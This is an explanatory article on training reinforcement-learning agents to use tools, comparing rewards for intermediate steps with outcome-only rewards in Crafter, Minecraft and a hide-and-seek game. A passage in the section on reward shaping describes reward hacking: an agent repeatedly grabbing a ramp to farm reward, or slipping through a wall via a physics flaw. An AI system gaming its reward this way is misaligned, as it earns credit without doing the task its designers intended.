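# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents to use tools: rewarding the steps or letting tool use emerge

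## What tool use, intermediate rewards and emergence mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise those scores. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games or control robots and, more recently, to train language models. Many of the tasks that agents learn call for tools, such as a box to climb on, a pickaxe to break stone, or a search engine to look up a fact.

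Designers can get an agent to use such tools in two ways. They can reward intermediate steps, such as picking up the box, or they can reward only the final result and see whether the agent learns to use the box without help. The choice affects how much the agent has to discover, and possibly also what it ends up pursuing and how well people can predict its behaviour.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a room is divided by a wall too high for the agent to climb. The agent starts on one side, and a target lies on the other. A ramp lies in a corner on the agent's side. If the agent drags the ramp to the wall, it can walk up and drop down next to the target.

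The *state* is everything about the room that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the agent and the ramp and whether the agent is holding the ramp. The *actions* are what the agent can do at each step. Here there are six: moving in each of four directions, grabbing, and letting go. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that is very often zero. The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, a function that gives the probability of each action in every state. Before training, the agent chooses its actions almost at random. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the target or runs out of time, say after 50 steps, and the room then resets.

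Training aims to raise the *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 20 is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, at the start of the episode. The same reward at step 40 is worth about 0.14. So the quicker route scores higher even without a separate reward for speed.

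A common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs a batch of episodes, then raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This only works if some episodes turn out better than others, so the policy does not improve when every episode in the batch earns zero.

The other difficulty is deciding which of twenty actions deserve credit for a reward that comes at step 20. Many algorithms deal with this by estimating the *value* of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. States next to the target acquire a high value first. The state with the ramp against the wall gains value next, because it leads to them, and then the state with the ramp in hand. States that involve a tool can therefore become valuable to the agent even if its designers never rewarded tool use directly.

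### Two kinds of tool

Research on simulated worlds took its idea of a tool from the study of animals. In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a classic animal experiment, the trap-tube task, on a 12-by-12 grid. In the original, a monkey or a crow must use a stick to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. They also collected definitions of tool use from the zoological literature. Benjamin Beck's, from 1980, requires the user to hold or carry the object during use or just before it, and to be responsible for placing it properly. By that standard, an agent that drags the ramp to the wall is using a tool, but one that walks up a ramp already there is not. For their own work, Wenke and colleagues preferred a definition by Robert St Amant and Thomas Horton, which also counts objects that mediate the flow of information between the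 user and its surroundings.

Some simulated tools are much more abstract than a ramp. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers wood, makes a pickaxe at a table, and can then collect stone. The pickaxe stays in an inventory, and having it lets the agent collect certain materials without ever aiming or swinging it.

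A language model's tools are computer programs. The model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists the resulting limits: the model's knowledge is frozen, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable even at adding numbers. Outside programs can fill these gaps. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) starts from the zoologists' wording and defines a tool as a function that runs outside the model, taking inputs and returning an output. The model uses a tool by writing a request, known as a *tool call*.

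The model's input contains the user's question and a description of each available tool. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format. Software then runs the program and adds the result to the input, and the model either makes another call or gives its final answer. The program may be a search engine, a code interpreter, or a routine that crops an image and returns the enlarged detail. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024), a survey that adopts the same definition, distinguishes built-in tools from those that developers write themselves. It counts among the built-in tools a "thinking tool", which the model calls to reason midway through a task. This stretches the definition, since the model still does the reasoning itself.

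An early example was *Toolformer* (2023), which tested whether a model called GPT-J could learn to decide when to call a calculator and other tools. It learned from text with tool calls inserted, without reinforcement learning. Developers have since also trained tool calling with rewards, and the terms from the ramp task still apply. The state is the text so far, the policy is the model, an action is the next piece of text (or, more loosely, a whole tool call), and an episode runs from the question to the final answer. An important difference is that the ramp agent starts with random movements, while a language model has already read a great deal of human writing, including writing about search engines and code, so its first attempts are far from random. A result about how easily one kind of agent discovers a tool may therefore not hold for the other.

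### Rewarding the result or the steps

The simplest way to reward the ramp task is to give the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the target and nothing otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer. The designers can also add *intermediate rewards* for steps towards the goal. Here is the same successful episode under both schemes.

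| Event | Outcome reward only | With intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first grabs the ramp (step 6) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ramp first stands against the wall (step 15) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agent reaches the target (step 20) | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The difference between the two schemes matters early in training, but not once the agent can solve the task. An agent that picks among six actions at random completes one particular 20-step solution about once in 3.7 quadrillion tries (6²⁰). Many other sequences also succeed within 50 steps, so the true odds are better, but still poor. One particular six-step path that ends with grabbing the ramp comes up once in 46,656 tries, and there are many such paths too. Because the second scheme rewards the grab, it gives the algorithm different rewards to compare long before the agent first crosses the wall.

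A reward is *sparse* when an agent acting at random almost never receives it. In the trap-tube grid of Wenke and colleagues, the agent received a reward of 1 if it reached the food within 50 steps and 0 if it failed. Plain PPO did not solve the task in any of five runs, each of 256,000 episodes. The researchers then added a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly, and all five runs succeeded. This bonus fits neither column of the table, because it rewards any kind of surprise, whether or not the stick is involved. The agents learned to use the tool without being rewarded specifically for it, but they needed more than the outcome reward. Five runs on one small grid are limited evidence, but they do show that a sparse reward can prevent an agent from learning a task.

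Crafter has the most orderly intermediate rewards. Hafner lists 22 *achievements*, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe or waking up safely after sleep, and the agent receives +1 the first time it reaches each of them in an episode. It also gains or loses 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Some achievements stand alone, while others form chains. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, a table, coal, iron and wood; the furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe. Hafner describes the reward as sparse, which is strictly true of the achievements at the far end of the chain but not of the easy ones, since an agent acting at random had an average return of 2.1 per episode in his tests.

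Researchers call adding such rewards *reward shaping*, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who used "shaping" to mean training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. To teach a pigeon to bowl, he and his colleagues began by rewarding it for looking at the ball.

In the table, the agent earns 0.2 only the first time it grabs the ramp. If the designers rewarded every grab instead, an agent could walk to the corner, then grab and release the ramp until time ran out, making 23 grabs. Its discounted return would be about 1.44, against 0.63 for an agent that crosses the wall in 20 steps, so training would push the policy towards the corner. This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend. The algorithm is working correctly, because the designers did reward grabbing. Outcome rewards can be hacked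 too. If a flaw in the simulated physics lets the agent slip through the wall, it still earns the full 1. Intermediate rewards give the designers more rewards to get right, although one form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

### What "emergent" and "unprompted" claim

*Emergent tool use* is tool use that agents learn in training without a specific reward for it. The best-known case is a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams earned rewards only for staying hidden or for keeping the other side in view, but the agents learned to use boxes and ramps. The paper contrasts this with earlier work, in which designers gave agents an explicit incentive to handle tools.

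Calling tool use emergent means only that the reward function does not reward it directly. The behaviour still depends on reward, because the reward for the result propagates back to the use of the tool through the values of the states in between. It also depends on the designers' choices. Baker and colleagues put the boxes and ramps into the world and gave every agent one action for grabbing objects and another for locking them in place. Similarly, the room in the ramp task contains a single movable object, and one of the six actions is "grab".

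Emergent tool use is a more significant finding when the list of actions reveals less about the tools. Crafter has 17 actions, with a separate one for each tool, so making an iron pickaxe takes a single command that has no effect until the materials are in the inventory. Suppose the achievement rewards were removed and agents rewarded only for diamonds still made pickaxes. That would be emergent tool use by the definition, and it would require impressive exploration because the chain of steps is long. But the idea of a pickaxe would have come from the designer, who included an action for making one. An agent that stacked loose objects into a staircase using only general movements would have discovered more.

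Tool use that emerges in language models is often called "unprompted", which can mean either that the user's request didn't ask for the tool or that training didn't reward its use. A model that searches unasked because training gave a bonus for searches is unprompted only in the first sense. As the account of tool calling in *OpaqueToolsBench* makes clear, even a model that is unprompted in both senses is normally given a description of the search tool, so it has to discover that searching helps but not that the tool exists.

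### Four things to predict

Claims that one training method is more predictable than the other tend to combine four separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Designers who reward an agent for grabbing the ramp can expect it to grab the ramp. If they reward it only for reaching the target, they should expect whatever behaviour gets it across, with or without the ramp. Rewarding steps does not rule out unrewarded behaviours, however. Hafner reports that Crafter agents built tunnels, bridges and houses, although none of these is among the game's achievements.

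A designer who knows which behaviour will emerge may still be unable to predict when. The five successful trap-tube runs took 102,000 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 60,000, even though only the random seed differed between them. When training is expensive, this variation could lead someone to stop a run before the behaviour appears.

Results can be consistent across runs with the same settings but change when a setting changes. In the trap-tube experiment, the agent failed to learn with all five random seeds without the curiosity bonus and succeeded with all five when the bonus was added. Someone who had repeated only the runs without the bonus would have seen consistent results and wrongly concluded that such agents can't learn to use the stick.

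Wenke and colleagues also tested how trained agents handled situations they had not met. They moved and turned the stick and the tube, changed the colours of the objects, and swapped appearances so that an object that looked like a trap might behave as the stick. Agents that had mastered the original task failed on every altered version, except where the alteration reproduced the original. Training on altered versions from the start helped only partly. With the curiosity bonus, agents solved 24.4% of the tasks that combined all three changes, and none of those that changed only the colours. The authors expected that more computing power might eventually be enough.

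All of these are failures of skill, which are easy to see. It is harder to predict what an agent will do in a new situation where its skills still work but the tool has become pointless. If someone leaves a door in the wall open, an agent that has learned to use a ramp may walk straight through the door, or it may fetch the ramp from the corner first.

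## The case for rewarding each step

The main argument for intermediate rewards is that an untrained agent will rarely complete a task with many steps by chance. Suppose a task requires six steps, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of completing each step once it has completed the previous ones. It will finish the whole task about once in a million episodes (0.1⁶). If only the finished task earns a reward, the training algorithm has nothing to learn from until that happens.

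If every step earns a reward, about ten episodes in a batch of a hundred will include the first step, which is enough for an algorithm such as PPO to make that step more likely. Once the agent takes the first step reliably, the second appears in about one episode in ten, and the same holds for each later step. The agent then faces six problems with odds of one in ten instead of one with odds of one in a million. It waits about 60 episodes in total for its first successes, plus the time the algorithm needs to make each step reliable. In general, a chain of n steps with probability p each takes about (1/p)ⁿ episodes to complete by luck, but only about n/p when every step is rewarded. Adding a seventh step here would raise the first figure from one million to ten million episodes and the second from 60 to 70.

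This calculation is idealised because it assumes that the agent never fails at a step it has learned. If each learned step worked only half the time, the agent would complete the sixth step in one episode out of 320. That is still far better than one in a million, but long sequences stay hard even with a reward for every step.

Odds of one in ten are close to those in Crafter, a simple game. Hafner recorded how often an agent acting at random reached each achievement. It collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%. So about one in six of the episodes with wood led to a table, and about one in fifteen of those with a table led to a pickaxe. The agent collected stone, which requires the pickaxe, in 0.0% of episodes.

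### Rewards on the way to a diamond

Most of the evidence comes from Minecraft, a three-dimensional game in which finding a diamond takes a chain of tools similar to the one in Crafter. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a contest, described in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*. In their ObtainDiamond task, the agent starts with nothing at a random place and has 15 minutes of game time to find a diamond. They considered this practically impossible by random exploration, so they added smaller rewards for the items a player needs along the way.

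Two later projects kept the idea but changed the reward amounts. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. (Bowen Baker also led the hide-and-seek study.) Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen in its environment and practises on those predictions. *Nature* published a version in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The three projects rewarded items as follows.

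| Item | MineRL contest (first one only) | VPT (each one, up to a limit) | DreamerV3 (first one only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8, up to 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1/20, up to 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1/16, up to 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1, once | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1, once | 1 |
| Stone | 16 | 1/11, up to 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1, once | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1, once | 1 |
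| Coal | none | 2/5, up to 5 | none |
| Torch | none | 1/8, up to 16 | none |
| Iron ore | 64 | 4/3, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 4/3, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 4, once | 1 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 8/3, no limit | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | none | 8, no limit | none |

In the contest, a perfect episode earns a total reward of 1,571, about 65% of which comes from the diamond. In DreamerV3, the diamond earns the same reward as the first log. Hafner and colleagues chose equal rewards to make the total easy to interpret, since it is roughly the number of milestones reached. They also added or subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health gained or lost, but say they did not check whether this helped.

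The VPT rewards are the most elaborate. A player needs many planks but only one crafting table, and an agent that earned a full point for every plank might keep collecting planks and never make the table. Baker and colleagues therefore divided the reward for a bulk item by the number they expected a player to gather, so that 20 planks together are worth as much as one table. They also limited the total reward for each item except diamonds and diamond pickaxes, which they wanted the agent to keep producing. These limits cap what the agent could earn from a loop like the one with the ramp.

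Intermediate rewards also help with discounting. DreamerV3 uses a discount rate of 0.997, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 steps, to find a diamond. At the start of the episode, a reward of 1 for finding it is therefore worth about 5 × 10⁻³². If only the diamond were rewarded, an agent would have practically no reason, on its first step, to walk towards a tree rather than stand still. A reward for the first log gives it a reason within the first minute. Designers could instead move the discount rate closer to 1, but the algorithm would then have to estimate returns over a much longer and noisier stretch of play.

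### What agents achieved with them

The contest's item rewards were not enough for any team to obtain a diamond, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020), although the best team's agent got as far as the penultimate prerequisite. The organisers allowed each entry only 8 million frames of play, about 110 hours, and gave the teams a large set of recordings of people playing. With so little play allowed, copying people helped far more than item rewards did. The winning entry, which used the recordings, scored 61.61 on average. The runner-up, which trained its agent entirely on the recordings with no trial and error, scored 42.41. An entry that used reinforcement learning without the recordings came ninth with 7.87, about what an agent earns for a log, planks and a stick.

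VPT shows why this can happen. Its agent used a mouse and keyboard as a person would. To reach the first milestone, collecting a log, a player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. Baker and colleagues put the chance that a random policy does so at (1/2)⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion. Splitting a long task into short ones doesn't help if the agent is this unlikely to complete the first. When they trained an agent from random behaviour with all the rewards in the table, it earned almost nothing. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

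They solved this by starting with imitation. They paid people to play while software recorded the keys they pressed, and used these recordings to train a model that infers key presses from video. They ran this model on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet and trained a policy to imitate the key presses it inferred. The policy could chop trees and occasionally build a crafting table, but never got further down the chain. With further training on the item rewards, it learned to mine iron ore and craft furnaces, but got stuck there because it almost never smelted an ingot. They then repeated the reward training, starting from a policy that had also imitated videos of the opening minutes of the game. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, this agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding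 rates for people given the same task were 57%, 15% and 12%.

Imitation made the early items likely enough for the rewards to take effect, and the rewards then took the agent well past what it did by imitation alone. This combination depended on a penalty that Baker and colleagues added for drifting away from the imitated policy. When they removed the penalty, progress stopped at the crafting table. Their explanation is that while the agent was learning to gather logs, training overwrote the skills it would need later, before those skills had earned any reward. All these runs used item rewards, so they show how much imitation added, but not how the imitating agent would have done with a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone.

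Hafner and colleagues call DreamerV3 the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch", meaning without human recordings to imitate or a curriculum (a sequence of practice tasks that get harder). The agent did get intermediate rewards, earning +1 for each of the twelve milestones in the table. The researchers also included in its input the most it had held of each item, so it could tell which milestones it had already reached. They trained ten agents for 100 million steps each. All ten found at least one diamond, but at the end of training they obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes. Scientific American (2025) reported Hafner's estimate that DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond.

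DreamerV3 and the VPT agent had different controls, which helps explain how DreamerV3 could learn tasks that VPT had described as impossible to learn from scratch. DreamerV3 crafted items with single commands, while the VPT agent had to drag them around a menu with a mouse. Hafner and colleagues also adopted a setting from earlier work that made blocks break faster, because a policy that acts partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed for long enough. Much like imitation in VPT, these aids helped the agent reach the early milestones often enough to learn from the rewards.

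The milestone rewards alone do not explain DreamerV3's success. Hafner and colleagues gave the same rewards to three older algorithms, and none of them found a diamond. Out of a possible 12 or so per episode, DreamerV3 earned 9.1, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. On a separate set of 14 tasks, the researchers found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on the signals from rewards. An algorithm that learns this much about its world without rewards may need fewer of them, but this is a guess, because every Minecraft run had all twelve milestone rewards.

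### Comparisons with and without the rewards

Measuring what intermediate rewards contribute requires removing them and changing nothing else. The Minecraft projects did not do this for the diamond task, but Guss and colleagues did it for a simpler one, in which an agent used a compass to walk to a spot 64 metres away. In the sparse version, the agent received a reward of 100 on arrival and nothing before. In the other version, it also received a small reward at every step for getting closer and lost as much for moving away.

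A standard algorithm called DQN scored 0 in the sparse version and 55.59 in the version with rewards for approaching. The second score could have come entirely from approaching, because an agent that walks right up to the target and never touches it collects about 64. A DQN agent first trained on human recordings gives a better comparison. It scored 6.00 in the sparse version, so it reached the target in 6% of episodes. With rewards for approaching it scored 94.96, and since at most 64 of that can come from getting closer, it must have reached the target in at least 31% of episodes. The extra rewards therefore made success at least five times as frequent. However, the task involves no tools, and in open country getting closer is nearly always the right move.

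Crafter has a comparison that does involve tools. Hafner trained DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, with the achievement rewards. He also trained Plan2Explore, which he built on DreamerV2 with the same settings but without any reward from the game. It was driven by curiosity, seeking out situations it expected to learn from. Each agent had a million steps. For some of the achievements on the way to a diamond, the table shows the share of all training episodes in which each agent reached them, with human experts for comparison.

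| Achievement | Random actions | Curiosity only | Achievement rewards | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 46.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |

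The rewarded agent's advantage grew along the chain, as expected from the arithmetic. It collected wood about twice as often as the curious agent, made a wooden pickaxe 18 times as often and collected stone about 85 times as often. But it had stone in 42.7% of episodes and made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, or about one in 200 of the episodes in which it had stone. To craft the pickaxe, the agent must stand near a table with both wood and stone in its inventory, which is hard after it has just used up its wood and walked off to a mountain. The designer chooses how a list of achievements divides a task, and some of the pieces may still be large. With 50 million training steps instead of one million, DreamerV2 did learn to make stone tools and, rarely, iron ones.

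Curiosity helped much less here than in the trap-tube experiment, but the trap-tube agent was also rewarded for reaching the food, while Plan2Explore received no reward from the game. Hafner compares rewarding everything with rewarding nothing, which does not show how a curious agent would do if it were also rewarded for diamonds. That case matters most to someone who wants to reward only the result.

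### Later work has kept the milestones

Research since then has mostly changed the algorithms and kept the rewards. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) trains agents on Crafter for ten times as many frames as Hafner allowed, still with +1 for each achievement. *CrafterDojo* (2025) gives the same reward rule, including the 0.1 for health, and compares Crafter to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers use to test image classifiers before moving to harder data. *Craftax* (2024) reimplemented Crafter to run about 250 times faster and added a larger, harder game, on which existing methods made little progress at the time. Faster simulation lets agents make more attempts, but if the odds of completing each link in a chain are one in ten, going from a million steps to 250 million adds only two or three links.

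Dreamer 4 depends on its list of steps even more than DreamerV3 did. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted an agent that could learn to find diamonds without playing the game during training, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world would be slow and possibly dangerous. They used about 2,500 hours of recorded human play from the VPT project to train a model that predicts how the game responds to each action. Then they trained the agent by reinforcement learning inside that model.

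The recordings already contained a log of events such as crafting an item, and Hafner and colleagues used these events to define 20 tasks, each rewarded only on completion. The agent's input includes the current task, so it learns to pursue whichever one it receives. When they tested the agent in the real game, they gave it tasks in a fixed order that led step by step towards the diamond.

In 1,000 hour-long episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time, or in about seven episodes. The strongest rival that learned only by imitation, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Reinforcement learning also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation stage, with larger gains for harder items. These success rates are not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4% or VPT's 20%, because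 those agents practised in the game itself, with different controls and episode lengths.

### Steps that people can count

The other argument for listing steps is that people can see how far an agent has got. If the 2019 contest had counted only diamonds, every team would have scored zero, and the organisers could not have told a promising method from a hopeless one. With item rewards, they could rank the entries and see that the best agent had nearly reached the end of the chain. Guss and colleagues had said they chose the task partly because progress on it is easy to measure. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes the following year's contest, which kept the same task.

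Counting steps can also show what to fix. When the first VPT agent stopped improving, the record of items showed that it had ore and a furnace but no ingots. Baker and colleagues compared starting policies partly by whether they showed signs of smelting iron, and picked the one that did. If they had measured only the rate of diamond pickaxes, both policies would have scored zero for most of training.

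A total reward can hide this information, and so Crafter has a separate score. For each of the 22 achievements, Hafner takes the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached it, sᵢ, and combines the percentages in a geometric mean:

S = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. If an agent that never finds diamonds begins to find them in 1% of episodes, the sum rises by ln 2, or 0.69. If it collects wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90%, the sum rises by only 0.05. The extra wood earns more reward, however, adding 0.05 to the average return while the diamonds add 0.01. Hafner points out that an agent with limited capacity may therefore master the easy achievements and ignore the hard ones. In his tests, Rainbow earned a higher return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a lower score (4.3% against 4.6%), although the gap in returns is smaller than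 the variation between runs. DreamerV2 scored 10.0%, Plan2Explore 2.1% and human experts 50.5%.

Being able to see which steps an agent completes is a good reason to record them, but a much weaker reason to reward them. In Crafter, for example, Hafner scored Plan2Explore on the same 22 achievements without rewarding it for any of them. A designer who prefers outcome rewards can keep the same log and make the same diagnosis. Rewarding the listed steps does make the agent more likely to complete them, which gives the log something to record. A count also shows only that the agent obtained an item, not whether the step was sensible, so some designers have people approve individual steps instead.

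### Must the designer already know the steps?

The obvious objection to milestones is that they only work when someone already knows how to do the task. Minecraft has fixed recipes, and Baker and colleagues wrote their reward function by working backwards through them. They began with the diamond pickaxe, added the three diamonds and two sticks it requires, then the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, and so on down to logs. Designers cannot do this for tasks that have no recipe. Milestones also can't test whether an agent would discover for itself that pickaxes are useful, because they reward it for making them.

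The best reply is that knowing which steps a task requires is much easier than knowing how to carry them out. The VPT reward function has 15 lines, while a skilled player needs more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions to make a diamond pickaxe. The reward for an iron ingot contains no information about where to find ore, how to get out of a cave or what to do about monsters. The agent had to learn all of this. It also learned things that were not on the list of rewarded steps, such as mining in efficient patterns, going back to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burning its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron. For many practical tasks people know the main steps, and it seems wasteful to make an agent rediscover them at odds of one in a million. Developers who reward a language model for calling a search engine rely on the same sort of knowledge.

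The reply holds for tasks like these, but even in Minecraft the designers' knowledge was imperfect. Baker and colleagues rewarded coal because it is a good fuel and torches because they keep enemies away. They also rewarded a few spare logs. But the agent seldom burned the coal, placed the torches or gathered the extra logs. The mistake did little harm, because coal and torches together accounted for at most 4 of the 24 points available before the first diamond.

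A correct list of rewarded items can also mislead the agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can reach its next reward fastest by digging straight down for stone. But it needs a crafting table to turn that stone into a better pickaxe, and if it digs down at once, it leaves its table on the surface. A good player spends a few seconds picking up the table first. Baker and colleagues call the reward "deceptive" at this point. Stone and the stone pickaxe are both necessary, but rewarding them separately favours the fastest route to stone, which makes the stone pickaxe harder to reach.

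## The case for letting tool use emerge

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve and to leave open how. For example, a chess program should earn a reward for winning but not for taking pieces, because rewarding captures may teach it to take pieces even when that loses the game. In the ramp task, following this advice would mean rewarding the agent for reaching the target and dropping the 0.2 reward for grabbing the ramp.

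Designers who follow the rule can still pass on what they know. Sutton and Barto suggest putting it into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how valuable each state is. For example, an agent could start with a high estimate for the state "ramp against the wall". It would try to reach that state early on, and experience would correct the estimate if the ramp turned out to be useless. A reward for putting the ramp there would remain even if doing so was useless. The VPT researchers gave their agent an initial policy learned from human players, but they also rewarded the items.

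The same textbook describes an exception for agents that have little time or computing power, or can't observe what their designers care about. Training such an agent towards a different goal can bring it closer to the designers' goal than training on that goal directly. Sutton and Barto compare this to taste. Animals can't measure how nutritious a food is, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours. Someone who rewards an agent for getting logs and pickaxes could appeal to this exception, since an agent rewarded only for diamonds may never find one. Anyone who wants to keep to the rule therefore has to show how an agent could discover tools without being rewarded for using them.

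### A game with no reward for tools

The best-known attempt to let tool use emerge is the hide-and-seek game of Baker and colleagues. They simulated a play area with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent can move, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent has a 135-degree field of view in front of it, which objects and walls can block, and 30 sensors that measure distances in all directions.

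An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers earn the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, so no agent earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

Baker and colleagues contrast their work with four earlier projects in which designers gave agents an incentive to handle tools. These projects include work with real robots and an agent that solved construction tasks in a two-dimensional world.

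The hide-and-seek reward is much less sparse than a reward for obtaining a diamond, which arrives once, after thousands of correct steps. Hiders and seekers get a score at every step once the preparation phase ends, so PPO can learn from differences in reward from the start of training. The reward still follows Sutton and Barto's rule, because staying hidden is the hiders' goal rather than a step towards it. But the experiment doesn't show that agents can discover tools when they almost never receive a reward.

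A hider that moves a box at step 10 still cannot benefit until step 97. Baker and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.998, so a reward at step 97 keeps 84% of its value when discounted back to step 10 (0.998⁸⁷). At the ramp example's rate of 0.95, it would keep about 1%, and the hider would have very little reason to prepare.

### How opponents make a tool worth using

Both teams learn at the same time by playing each other, which researchers call *self-play*. The agents share a single policy, which takes each agent's team as an input, so every agent faces opponents about as good as itself.

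Improving opponents can create an incentive to build a shelter. Suppose that when the seekers wander at random, a hider in the open stays hidden for 80% of the 144 scored steps and scores 144 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 86. Suppose also that a shelter made of boxes would hide it for 95% of the steps, for a score of about 130. The shelter is then worth about 44 points, and a hider that builds part of one by chance may gain too little for the algorithm to detect. Once the seekers learn to chase, a hider in the open stays hidden for only 10% of the steps and scores about −115. The shelter still earns about 130, so it is now worth about 245 points. Building a shelter has become more than five times as valuable because the opponents have improved, even though the designers haven't changed the reward.

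The shelter in turn gives seekers a reason to use ramps. While hiders stand in the open, a seeker gains nothing by moving a ramp. Once they hide behind boxes, nearly every episode goes badly for the seekers, so an episode in which a seeker happens to climb in from a ramp goes unusually well by comparison. PPO makes the actions in that episode more likely. As seekers get better with ramps, hiders lose points for any ramp they leave available, so they gain by dealing with it first.

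These figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one Baker and colleagues describe. They call the result an *autocurriculum*, a term from earlier work by Joel Leibo and others for a sequence of increasingly hard problems that competing agents set one another. They compare it to evolutionary arms races, in which one species' new strategy changes the problem its neighbours face. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) make the same point formally by treating the other players' actions as part of the rules that determine what happens next for any one player. When the seekers improve, the hiders in effect face a new environment that no person had to design.

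*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) explains why training competing agents might be better than training a single agent. A lone agent stops improving once it has mastered its task. People can write more tasks for it, but that takes a lot of work and still limits how complex its behaviour can become. Competing agents keep changing the task for one another, and they find new strategies just by following their rewards, which the paper calls "exploration by exploitation". However, an agent still has to find each new strategy by chance before the algorithm can reinforce it, and although competition makes these discoveries more valuable, it doesn't necessarily make them more frequent.

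### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues saw six strategies appear in order. The episode counts are approximate.

| Strategy | What the agents learn to do | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | Early training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
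| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The agents developed new strategies at very uneven intervals. After hiders built the first forts, seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps, but hiders then needed only 10 million to respond. Hiders already knew how to move and lock boxes by then, which probably helped.

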